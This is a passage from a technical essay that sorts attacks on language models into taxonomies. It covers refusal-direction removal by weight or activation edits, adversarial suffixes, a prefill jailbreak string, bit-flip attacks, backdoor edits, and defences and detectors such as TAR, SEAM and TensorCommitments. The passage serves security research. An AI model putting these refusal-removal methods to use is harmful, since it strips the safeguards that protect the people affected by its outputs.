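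Sorting by function and sorting by access give the same result for all five attacks but different results for fine-tuning through a hosted service. A customer who uploads harmful examples can change the function without write access to the weights. Sorting by access would therefore put that customer in a different category from someone who trains a downloaded copy on the same examples, even if the two resulting models were identical.

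### The same direction, suppressed through the prompt

Arditi and colleagues found that a prompt can remove the refusal direction, just as the edit does, so classifying attacks by whether they remove it would put some prompt attacks in the same class as the edit.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient to generate 100 20-token suffixes and selects one that works on a wide range of harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B. It then runs the model on 128 harmful instructions in three forms: alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations point strongly along the refusal direction when the instruction is alone or has the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, they look much like the activations for harmless instructions.

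Because the residual stream is a sum, the amount of the refusal direction in it is the sum of what each component contributes:

$$\hat r^\top x = \sum_c \hat r^\top o_c$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$. Arditi and colleagues picked out the eight attention heads that contributed most. (Each layer's attention part consists of several heads working side by side.) These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less.

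Both attacks change the product $Wt$ that a component adds to the stream. Weight orthogonalization changes the matrix $W$, which affects every prompt, whereas a suffix changes only $t$, so that $\hat r^\top Wt$ is small for that particular prompt.

This evidence comes from one suffix and one small model. Arditi and colleagues also note that it contrasts with earlier work, which found that adversarial suffixes did not much alter a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings may be compatible if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

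Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B and found a similar shift in attention. They measured how much of the attention output at the last token before the reply came from the suffix:

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\langle Y_{\text{suffix}},\, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

$Y$ is the whole attention output in a layer, and $Y_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix. If $Y = (3, 4)$ and the suffix contributes $(3, 3)$, the score is $21/25 = 0.84$, and the rest of the prompt accounts for the other 0.16. In the upper half of the layers, the adversarial suffixes in the comparison scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful instruction's contribution almost disappeared.

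Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of prompts, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same instruction. They took the successful run's attention outputs at the formatting tokens before the reply and copied them into the failed run. This made the failed attack succeed in most cases. The original attack, a crafted input, and the copied version, a direct edit to activations, both worked through the same internal signal.

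Prefilling, by contrast, does not change what the model computes while reading the prompt, because a token cannot influence the vectors of earlier tokens. Kwon trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from the activations at the last prompt token. In four small models, its average score for harmful requests that the model went on to answer was between 0.91 and 0.98, about as high as for those it refused. Sorting attacks by their effect at that token would therefore put the suffix Arditi and colleagues studied in the same class as the direct edits, and prefilling in a different one, even though suffixes and prefilling both work only by supplying tokens.

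## The case for a third kind of attack

If neither label fits, the simplest fix is to let the attacker in Barreno and colleagues' 2010 games alter the classifier after training, a move those games lack.

### One more move

Let the attacker also choose an operator $T$, which takes a finished classifier and returns another one:

$$T:\ \Omega \to \Omega$$

The extended game runs like this:

1. The defender chooses the learning procedure $H$.
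2. The attacker chooses $T$ and $A_E$, and also $A_T$ if the attacker can influence the training data.
3. Training produces $f = H(X)$, as before.
4. The attacker applies $T$, which gives $f' = T(f)$.
5. $A_E$ supplies the evaluation data $E$, and the defender pays

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\big(x, f'(x), y\big)$$

If $T$ returns $f$ unaltered, the game is one of the two original ones. For weight orthogonalization, $T$ edits the matrices that write to the residual stream. For activation ablation, $T$ inserts the subtraction into the running model. The attacker may use data, such as the harmful and harmless prompts, to work out $T$, but that data never enters $X$.

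This notation is slightly simplified, because an attacker edits stored weights or a running program rather than an abstract function. Two models that compute the same function with different internals could respond differently to the same edit. This argument requires only that $f'$ can differ from $f$.

$T$ changes the function being evaluated. $A_E$ cannot do this, because the exploratory game always evaluates $H(X)$, whatever messages the attacker sends. $A_T$ can change the function, but only to one that $H$ would produce from some training set.

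An attacker can sometimes reach the same cost by choosing data cleverly as by editing the trained filter, but not always. Suppose that $H$ ignores its training data and always returns a filter that blocks every message, and let the cost again be the number of spam messages that get through. The cost is then 0 for every choice of $A_T$ and $A_E$. An attacker who edits the finished filter to accept everything, and then sends 100 advertisements, raises the cost to 100. Nobody would use such a filter, but one counterexample is enough to show that $T$ cannot be reduced to either data procedure.

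With a more sensible filter, the two attacks differ when the defender retrains. After a causative attack, $f = H(X)$ still holds, so running $H$ again on the stored training data gives the same bad classifier. Running $H$ again after an edit gives the original $f$, if $H$ is deterministic. Retraining from scratch therefore undoes an edit even if the defender never noticed it, but to undo a causative attack the defender has to find and remove the poisoned examples.

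### The spam filter, edited on disk

Suppose the dishonest technician opens the two-word filter's file and sets the score of "watch" to zero. The plain advertisement now scores 3, below the limit of 5, and gets through.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Stored score of "watch" | Message sent | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3 | Plain advertisement | 6, blocked |
| Causative | The training mail | 1 | Plain advertisement | 4, accepted |
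| Exploratory | The message | 3 | Advertisement for a "w4tch" | 3, accepted |
| Edit | The stored table | 0 | Plain advertisement | 3, accepted |

The last row has no poisoned mail and no disguised words. If the spammer sends 100 plain advertisements, the cost rises from 0 to 100, even though the messages and the training set are the same.

This example involves no neural network or refusal direction. Someone could have edited a spam filter this way in 2006, so the framework had this gap before language models, although it only began to matter in practice with open-weight models.

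### Integrity and availability

Of the three axes, the new move affects only influence. Barreno and colleagues explain that this axis determines the sequence of moves in the game, while the other two determine the general shape of the cost function. The cost function still takes a message, the classifier's answer and the true label, even if someone has edited the classifier, so the distinctions between integrity and availability, and between targeted and indiscriminate attacks, carry over. With a third value on the influence axis, the eight classes become twelve.

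Raising the spam filter's blocking threshold from 5 to 1,000 lets in practically all spam, which is an indiscriminate integrity attack. Lowering it to 0 blocks every message, because no word has a negative score. This is an indiscriminate availability attack. Barreno and colleagues mention an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block traffic to a competitor's web store. A merchant with access to the filter's file could carry out a targeted availability attack by giving the competitor's name a score of 5.

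For a language model, removing the refusal direction is still an indiscriminate integrity attack. Adding the direction does the reverse. At the layer where the attacker found the difference in means $r$, the edit is

$$x' = x + r$$

In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. These refusals are false positives, so adding the direction is an availability attack. An attacker who has measured the direction can also remove it, which is an integrity attack.

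*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more selective edit that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker changes a subset of the model's parameters so that the trigger leads to the output the attacker wants, without the large poisoned dataset that such attacks usually need. Since the model should behave normally on other inputs, this edit is much closer to the targeted end of the specificity axis than refusal removal is.

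A clumsy edit can violate both goals at once. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well open-weight models withstand modification, counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its other abilities. In the main results, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, may fall by at most 10% of its original value. When the researchers dropped this limit and searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B they could make by fine-tuning, the model they found scored 18% on the test, down from 59%. In the Berkeley terms, the limit excludes integrity attacks that also do substantial availability damage. The limit seems sensible for direct edits too, since an attacker who wants useful answers gains little from a model that can no longer give them.

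### Later names for the class

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) is the source of the rule that exploratory attacks "do not tamper with the targeted model". It also came close to naming the missing class. It describes two broad ways an attacker can alter a model during training: changing the training data, or tampering with the learning algorithm, which it calls logic corruption.

One could force the direct edit into logic corruption. Running $H$ and then $T$ gives the same result as running a single corrupted procedure:

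$$f' = T(H(X)) = (T \circ H)(X)$$

But the developer ran $H$ uncorrupted, perhaps months before the attacker appeared. The equation shows that two histories can end in the same model, but that doesn't make them the same attack. Papernot and colleagues rule out tampering in the inference phase, so the edit doesn't fit there either. They do mention that someone could "corrupt the model" when they discuss the parts of a system that an adversary might attack, but they don't give this its own class.

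By 2024, several classes of attack covered changes to a finished model. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts security threats largely by the access each requires. Its "model modification" class is for attackers who can overwrite a model's weights, and it includes flipping individual bits, hijacking the model's file and inserting extra modules. Weight orthogonalization would clearly belong there. Activation ablation fits less well because it overwrites no weights, although one could perhaps describe the subtraction it adds as an inserted module.

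Qi and colleagues also put fine-tuning in this class, including fine-tuning through a provider's service. The extended game would treat fine-tuning through a service differently, because the causative game already covers uploading examples without needing $T$.

Yang and colleagues divide attacks into three groups by whether the attacker changes nothing, the input or the model. They split "model-change attacks" into poison-based, training-based and edit-based ones. Unlike Qi and colleagues, they separate direct edits from fine-tuning. However, they put edits in the same top-level group as training-data poisoning, the textbook causative attack, even though the causative class leaves edits out.

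The edit-based jailbreaks in their survey differ from refusal removal. The attackers remove the system prompt or change sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. If $f$ is the function from tokens to next-token probabilities, removing the system prompt changes the input to $f$, and changing the temperature changes what the software does with its output. Deleting a direction changes $f$ itself. Yang and colleagues expected that such edits would not become a mainstream attack, because hosted models such as GPT-4 do not let users modify the important parameters. That reasoning does not apply to open-weight models.

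"Model tampering" is the name that best fits both direct edits. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) define tampering attacks as those that modify a model's latent (internal) activations or weights, and contrast them with input-space attacks, which work through the prompt. They cite the refusal-direction work by Arditi and colleagues in their discussion of latent-space attacks. Their discussion of weight-space attacks covers only fine-tuning, but their list of these attacks also includes pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Weight-space tampering is therefore broader than fine-tuning in their usage, and weight orthogonalization belongs in it.

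Hossain and colleagues adopt this definition and name abliteration as one of the things that make tampering more accessible. They also describe ablating refusal directions as a form of tampering. Yet eight of the nine attacks in their main comparison are versions of fine-tuning, and the ninth perturbs the model's internal representations to draw out harmful answers. None deletes a refusal direction. So although the definition covers direct edits, a model's score on these attacks mostly measures how well it withstands fine-tuning.

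They also count accidents as tampering, such as harmless fine-tuning that happens to weaken refusals. The Berkeley taxonomy covers only attacks, and so does the game with $T$, because it requires someone who gains from the defender's losses.

The table shows where three ways of removing refusal from a downloaded model would go under each scheme. Some placements follow from the scheme's definitions rather than from anything the researchers wrote about that method.

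| Scheme | Activation ablation | Weight orthogonalization | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Unclear, perhaps model modification | Model modification | Model modification |
| Yang and colleagues | Model-change, edit-based | Model-change, edit-based | Model-change, training-based |
| Che and colleagues | Latent-space tampering | Weight-space tampering | Weight-space tampering |
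| Hossain and colleagues | Representation-space tampering | Weight-space tampering | Weight-space tampering |
| 2010 game with $T$ added | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |

Only Yang et al. put the two direct edits, weight orthogonalization and activation ablation, in one category and fine-tuning in another. Che et al. and Hossain et al. group weight orthogonalization with fine-tuning and put activation ablation in a separate category.

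NIST, the US standards agency, published a version of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025, with keywords that include data poisoning, evasion, privacy breach and abuse (NIST, 2025). An edit made without training does not poison data, and it is not evasion if evasion means disguising an input. "Abuse" could describe what the attacker does with the edited model, but these terms alone do not show how to classify the edit itself.

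### An ordinary break-in?

A security engineer might object that $T$ does not belong in a taxonomy of attacks on learning. Someone who can overwrite a spam filter's file has already broken into the computer, and could just as easily delete the file or turn the filter off. The defences are the same as for any important file, such as restricting who can write to it and checking whether anybody has altered it.

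Qi and colleagues give this view some support. They list model weights, along with code, software libraries and configuration files, among the data that need protection from unauthorised changes. They also note that AI systems face conventional threats, such as an attacker tricking an employee into giving up a password and then stealing the weights. But they discuss such cases under system-level compromise and treat model modification as a separate threat.

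The objection seems right for the spam filter, because the technician can change the number beside a word without knowing anything about machine learning. It is less convincing for a language model. An attacker with write access can ruin the model, but one who wants to remove refusal and keep everything else also has to know which changes to make, and an ordinary break-in doesn't provide that knowledge.

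How well the edit works also depends on the model. In Young's tests, the same kind of edit worked far better on one OLMo model than on its successor. The attacker had full write access to both, so access control cannot explain the difference. It must come from what the models had learned or how they compute, much as some learners are easier to poison than others. That is a good reason to study the edit as an attack on a learning system.

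The Berkeley taxonomy does not follow this boundary strictly either, since it classes ordinary denial-of-service attacks as exploratory. The objection also assumes that the attacker must break into a system, but someone can edit a downloaded copy of the model without breaking into anything.

### Editing and training in one class

A more serious worry is that $T$ covers too much. It includes deleting one direction, fine-tuning for a month and replacing the model with a different one. Even an operator that ignores $f$ and always returns one fixed function meets the definition. Papernot and colleagues similarly note that a poisoning adversary with no limits can make a learner learn any function, so research on poisoning has to assume some limit on the attacker.

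The same should apply to $T$. Researchers could limit the number of examples the attacker has, the computing time, the rank of the change to each matrix, or the loss of ability that the attacker will accept. They could also specify whether the examples may include harmful answers. The 2024 edit would meet tight limits on most of these measures, but fine-tuning can need fewer examples than the edit's 320 prompts. Yang and colleagues cite an attack in which 100 harmful examples undid safety training based on 100,000, and Che and colleagues cite one on GPT-3.5 that needed only 10. The direct edit's main advantage is therefore that it requires no sample answers or end-to-end training.

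Whether these differences justify separate classes depends partly on whether the attacks behave differently. There is some evidence that they do. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the results of adversarial fine-tuning were distinct from those of all the other attacks, including pruning. But editing and training are hard to separate cleanly, because methods such as Arbitrary-Rank Ablation have features of both. It would probably be better to treat them as two ends of a range within $T$ and to state what data and computation each attack used, since a single class hides the difference if researchers don't report those details.

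### Two axes instead of a third box

The influence axis combines the question of what the attacker changes with the question of when. For a spammer, the two answers always went together. A taxonomy could separate the two questions, and Yang and colleagues already do something like this by recording whether each attack takes place in pretraining, in fine-tuning or while the model is in use.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When |
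|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Data | Before or during training |
| Logic corruption | Learning procedure | Before or during training |
| Weight orthogonalization | Weights | Between training and use |
| Fine-tuning a downloaded copy | Weights | Between training and use |
| Activation ablation | Activations | During use |
| Adversarial suffix | Input tokens | During use |
| Higher temperature | Sampling settings | During use |

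The two axes describe the attacks more precisely than a third category would, and they have practical uses. A company that compared the weights file on its server with a trusted copy would notice weight orthogonalization but not activation ablation, because ablation doesn't change the file. The axes also avoid the argument over whether changing the temperature is an edit to the model, since that change gets its own row.

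The drawback is that this classification separates two edits with identical effects but groups weight orthogonalization with fine-tuning, even though those two methods require different data and computation. Distinguishing weight orthogonalization from fine-tuning would require a third question about how the attacker worked out the change. The first question has six possible answers and the second has three, so there are already 18 combinations, many of which describe no plausible attack.

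The two axes are more informative for deciding which parts of a system to inspect, but $T$ seems preferable for the narrower problem of repairing the 2010 framework. It adds one move, leaves the cost function and the other two axes unchanged, and puts both direct edits in the same class.

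## Whose copy of the model is edited

Adding $T$ to the 2010 game makes the direct edit one of the attacker's moves, but the game still assumes that the edit harms somebody. Whether it does depends on who was relying on the edited copy.

In a related distinction, Barreno and colleagues (2006) used "attack" for actions that target a learning system and "intrusion" for actions that target a computer system. Breaking into a server with a hostile packet is an intrusion, while feeding the server's detector bad training data so that it ignores the packet is an attack. The direct edit looks more like an attack by this definition, because it targets a trained model. But the detectors in the 2006 paper protect somebody other than the attacker, whereas a person who edits a downloaded model may be the only one who uses that copy.

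### Who the defender is

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues described security as protecting assets from attackers. They gave the attacker and the defender each a cost function, and pointed out that the two would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned. For simplicity, they usually assumed that whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains.

These roles are easy to assign for a spam filter on someone's own computer, because the owner chose the filter, controls it and has to read the spam that gets through. With an open-weight model, the developer chose the learning procedure, the person who downloaded the model controls the copy, and a third person may be harmed by its output.

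Whether ablation harms the defender can depend on who the defender is. On the 100 harmful instructions given to Llama-3 8B, ablation raised the number of unwanted responses from 5 to 99 for a defender who wants refusals. For a user who wants answers, the same edit lowered that number from 95 to 1.

### Editing a private copy

Suppose someone downloads a model, orthogonalizes its weights and runs it at home. If the user is the defender, then attacker and defender are the same person with the same goals, so there is no adversary by the 2010 test. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), a paper on detecting altered neural networks, counts any action on a model's weights by someone other than its creator or operator as an attack. The home user operates this copy, so the edit is not an attack by that standard.

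The other candidate is the developer, which trained the model to refuse and presumably wants it to keep refusing. Qi and colleagues lend this view some support by suggesting that a guardrail is a critical property of a system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the answers are too naive to be dangerous. That seems right for a model the developer still runs, but it is less convincing for a downloaded copy, where the developer no longer has a system to protect.

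Any harm falls mostly on outsiders, such as the person who receives malware that the model helped to write. These outsiders are not players in the 2010 game, and their losses count only if the defender's cost function includes them. Qi and colleagues associate safety with preventing harm to the outside world and security with protecting the system from attackers. In those terms, a private edit is mainly a safety problem, and it may not be a problem if the user only wants dialogue for a villain in a novel. Only the user can detect the edit, because the developer sees neither the copy nor its replies.

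### Passing an edited copy to others

Many people publish edited models and label them as such. Someone who downloads one gets what they asked for, so the situation is much the same as before. The situation changes if the uploader passes the edited model off as the original and, for example, a school builds a homework helper on it. The school is then the defender, since it chose the model and relies on its refusals, and the school and its pupils bear the harm. The uploader has attacked a trained model without an intrusion, because the school installed the file itself.

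If the developer publishes the hash of the original model file, the school could compare it with the hash of its own copy. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. A mismatch shows that the copy differs from the original but not what changed, and a legitimate compressed or fine-tuned version wouldn't match either.

A matching hash can also mislead, because the language model's file would still pass the check if the edit were somewhere else. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who hides a change to the activations inside a sparse autoencoder that people download separately. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a limited number of features, which researchers can often interpret.

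The more selective the edit, the harder it is for the school to notice from the model's behaviour. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a published face-recognition model with a hidden trigger, whose accuracy on ordinary test images had dropped by only 2.35% on average. Broad refusal removal is far easier to spot. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested testing a newly trained detector on a set of known intrusions, and the school could similarly try a few requests that the original model refuses.

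### Changing a model on a running server

Suppose a company runs the model as a service and an intruder gains control of its server. The company is the defender, and its customers may also be harmed. An intruder with enough access could orthogonalize the weights or insert the ablation step into the running program. Either change would be an attack on the model, separate from the break-in itself.

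Some attackers can change a model's weights without write permission. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip between 0 and 1. Research on such faults in neural networks goes back to at least 2017, the year of a fault-injection study cited in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026). *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, cites two influential studies from 2019, one of which introduced a step-by-step search for the most damaging bits.

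Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, applied the idea to refusal by flipping 5 to 25 bits in language models with billions of weights, which made the models comply with harmful requests. They did this to five models using Rowhammer on a real graphics processor, with attack success rates of 69% to 91%. Models with weaker safety training needed fewer flips.

Bit-flip attacks and weight orthogonalization both change the finished model and leave the training data and the prompt alone. But orthogonalization generally changes most of the entries in every matrix it edits, so an attacker who can flip only a few bits has to find a different edit. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) also treats bit flips as fundamentally different from input manipulation.

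*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia graphics processors of this type and used it to cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Nvidia recommends error correction as a defence, which repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as the first attack, enough that two or three occasionally occurred in the same block. On a card with error correction switched on, they caused a crash about once an hour and showed that an attacker could still gain full control of the host machine. The attacker must be able to run programs on the same processor, as customers who share one in a cloud service can. These experiments did not involve a language model.

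Lin and colleagues also describe two earlier cases in which researchers flipped bits. In one, the flips changed a model's weights and made it less accurate. In the other, the flips altered page tables, the records that control which program may use which part of memory, and let the researchers take over the whole system. In the 2006 terms, the first is an attack and the second an intrusion, although the physical fault is the same.

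### Detecting changes on a server

The company can check its own weights while the model runs. *RegionAlign* (2026), a paper on a newer fault-injection attack, cites a 2021 tool that uses hashes for this purpose and a lighter one from 2025 for language models. *BitFlipScope* (2025) is about finding and repairing the corrupted part of a language model. Checks on the weights alone would miss activation ablation.

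Customers cannot hash a file on someone else's server. Le Merrer and Trédan designed TamperNN for cases like this, in which the person checking can only send inputs and read the labels. The model's owner prepares a secret set of inputs, called markers, whose labels are likely to change if anybody alters the weights. A marker might lie close to the border between two labels. The owner records the original labels, sends the markers to the deployed model from time to time, and concludes that someone has changed the model if any label differs.

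If each marker has a probability $p$ of changing its label after an edit, and the markers behave independently, the chance of detecting the edit with $s$ markers is

$$c = 1 - (1-p)^s$$

With $p = 0.5$, seven markers give better than a 99% chance. With $p = 0.01$, it takes 459.

Le Merrer and Trédan tested the method on image classifiers, but the arithmetic also applies to a chat model if "refuse" and "comply" serve as the labels. An ablated Llama-3 8B refuses so rarely that one or two requests the original always refuses would probably expose it. However, TamperNN rules out false alarms only on the assumption that a model always gives the same output for the same input, and chat models usually choose tokens partly at random. An intruder could also switch ablation on only for certain users, and the owner's markers would then not detect it.

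Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, check the computation instead of the replies. They assume that the service may have altered the weights or activations, or may be running a cheaper model. The client has the intended model's weights but not the hardware to run it. In outline, the check works like this:

1. The service runs the model and returns the reply with a commitment, a short cryptographic tag that fixes the values of the activations.
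2. The client chooses some layers, and some entries within them, and asks for their values. The choice is partly random, so the service cannot predict it.
3. The service supplies the values with proofs that they match the tag.
4. The client recomputes the chosen entries from their inputs and the intended weights, and rejects the reply if any of them is off by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose the client checks an altered layer $\ell$ with probability $p_\ell$, a fraction $\rho_\ell$ of that layer's entries is wrong, and the client samples $k$ of them. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the probability that the client accepts the reply is at most

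$$1 - p_\ell\big[1 - (1-\rho_\ell)^k\big]$$

If the client checks the altered layer half the time, 10% of that layer's entries are wrong, and $k = 20$, the limit is about 56%. Activation ablation intervenes at every layer. If 10% of the entries in each layer were wrong, the client would always check an altered layer, and the limit would fall to about 12%. But the changes might be too small to exceed the tolerance on prompts whose activations contain little of the refusal direction.

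In tests on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, the method detected tampering with 96.02% accuracy. It added 98.6 milliseconds to a 10-second run for the service and 12 milliseconds for the client. An older method that proves every operation detected all the tampering but took 803 seconds. Baser and colleagues write that another earlier method can miss changes such as low-rank weight edits (which include weight orthogonalization) because it looks only at the last layer.

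The client needs the intended weights, so customers of a closed model could not run this check. The check also does not establish where a model came from. If the school had used the doctored file as its reference, an honest service running that file would pass every time.

### Weakening refusals by accident

People sometimes weaken a model's refusals while trying to do something else. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples to compute one steering vector to make models more willing to answer harmless requests and another to make them reply in JSON, a common data format. On 400 harmful requests, the first vector raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%. The second raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, while the share of valid JSON replies on a separate test rose from 61% to 74%.

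When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered Llama-3.1-8B with a feature associated with Portuguese, the model answered a harmful request it had previously refused. Even steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark covering nine aspects of safety, also finds that steering one safety behaviour routinely affects others.

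The cause is not settled. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested steering towards various traits on six models. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%, whereas steering towards some other traits made models safer. In five of the six models, the effect of steering combined with a simple jailbreak correlated strongly with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction (−0.92 to −0.95). Removing the overlapping part reduced the effect. Korznikov and colleagues, however, found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a known refusal direction.

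Both results could be right. Li and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of contrasting answers, while Korznikov and colleagues used random directions and autoencoder features, often at strengths close to the average length of the activations. Adding a vector that large might disrupt refusal even if it doesn't point along the refusal direction.

Here the operator who makes the edit is also the defender, so in the 2010 game the steering is part of the defender's procedure $H$, and the steered model is $f$. An attacker who then jailbreaks the model through prompts is making an ordinary exploratory attack on a weakness that the defender introduced. Xiong and colleagues also found that one automated jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests to the original Llama-2-7B and 95% of requests to the model with compliance steering. The operator bears some of the harm, along with anyone the answers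 are used against.

The operator knows about the steering but may not know about its side effect. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model with attacks before release, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes. *Steering Awareness* (2025) explores training a model to detect steering. As a side effect, this training raised the share of harmful requests that a model with 32 billion weights complied with from 1% to 23%, without any steering.

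An operator might use activation ablation to stop a medical assistant from refusing innocent questions. This is ordinary use, though it may be careless. If an intruder inserts the same formula into the same server, the edit is an attack on the model, made possible by the intrusion. Using the formula on a private copy is ordinary use, even if the user goes on to do harm with the answers. Classifying the edit therefore depends on who holds the copy and who relies on it, as well as on the formula.

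## Whether defences against training and prompting also stop the edit

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control who edits a copy, so any protection has to be in the model before release. In 2006 the Berkeley group listed defences for each class of attack, which suggests a practical test of the classification. Defences against harmful training should weaken the edit if it belongs with attacks through training, and defences against hostile prompts should weaken it if it belongs with attacks through input. Researchers have run several such tests, with mixed results.

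### The defences of 2006

Barreno and colleagues described their proposals as speculative. Their table pairs defences with attacks as follows.

| Attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Regularization, randomization | Regularization, randomization |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Regularization | Regularization |
| Exploratory, targeted | Information hiding, randomization | Information hiding |
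| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Information hiding | None listed |

Regularization adds a penalty to the training objective for functions that are complicated or far from what the designer expected. Suppose poisoned mail would pull the score of "watch" down to 1, while the designer expected 3. The filter could choose the score $w$ that minimises

$$(w-1)^2 + \lambda (w-3)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the score is 1, and with $\lambda = 3$ it is 2.5, so the same poisoned mail changes the score less. But the penalty applies only during the defender's training. Someone who edits the score directly from 3 to 1 never solves this minimisation, and neither does someone who orthogonalizes downloaded weights. The closest equivalent for an open-weight model is an extra term in the developer's training objective that makes later changes to the weights less effective. Most of the defences below work this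 way.

Randomization shifts the decision boundary by an unpredictable amount, which makes more work for an attacker who has only imperfect feedback. Publishing the weights removes that uncertainty, because the attacker can read the random values the developer drew. The table also lists randomization only as a defence against targeted attacks, whereas refusal removal is indiscriminate.

Information hiding means keeping the training data, the features or the state of the learner secret. Barreno and colleagues doubted how much this would help. With open weights, the learner's state is public, and keeping the training data secret hardly matters because attackers use their own prompts. The developer can still try to make the useful information hard to extract. Barreno and colleagues imagined a decision boundary that would be computationally intractable to exploit even with complete knowledge of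 the learner's state. They also suggested "disinformation", in which the learner alters what the adversary sees so that the adversary misjudges the learner's state. Two defences from 2026 resemble these ideas more than they resemble regularization.

### Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tested the edit on two safeguards against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack during training. The developer's software repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how strongly the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss after the attack:

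$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ falls as the attacked model leans towards refusal. A further loss keeps the model's ordinary replies and activations close to what they were.

SEAM is meant to defend against harmful fine-tuning. It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for harmless ones point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else.

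Kuo and colleagues applied both safeguards to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked it by prefilling its response with "Sure, here are some ideas. First, ..." and by editing its weights. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
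| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM hardly slowed the edit on AdvBench or HarmBench. TAR did better, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.0% to 47.4%. TAR also worked less well on another model, a Gemma model with about a billion weights, where the edit raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails from 5% to 76%.

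The rates for the Llama model count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions complied, which makes the edit look stronger than a single edited model would. Kuo and colleagues also reported rates for fewer versions, chosen at random or by their success on separate validation prompts. These are the results for SEAM.

| Requests | One random edit | 20 random edits | Best edit in validation | Best five in validation | All 96 |
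|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4% | 39% | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 4% | 49% | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 5% | 56% | 8% | 90% | 93% |

An attacker running the model locally can try 96 versions and keep the best answer, so the last column is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could get. It is a less fair comparison with the unedited model, which has no versions to search over, and the judge's mistakes accumulate over 96 attempts. The 84% on AdvBench is therefore stronger evidence against SEAM, because it came from one edited model. The same measure on HarmBench was only 8%, apparently because the edit that did best in validation was a poor choice for the test.

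The results for TAR conflict. The main comparison gives 33% on HarmBench for the full search, but the table of smaller budgets gives 77% for what its caption describes as the same search. The two figures are 62% and 68% on AdvBench, and they agree on BeaverTails. Kuo and colleagues don't explain the difference. It matters most on HarmBench, where the TAR model answered 29% of requests before any attack, so the edit either added almost nothing or more than doubled the rate.

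### Why training against gradient steps can miss a projection

Kuo and colleagues argue that these safeguards rest on the wrong assumption that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, when the attacker can just stop it from refusing.

There also seems to be a geometric reason. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the loss on harmless answers changes by about

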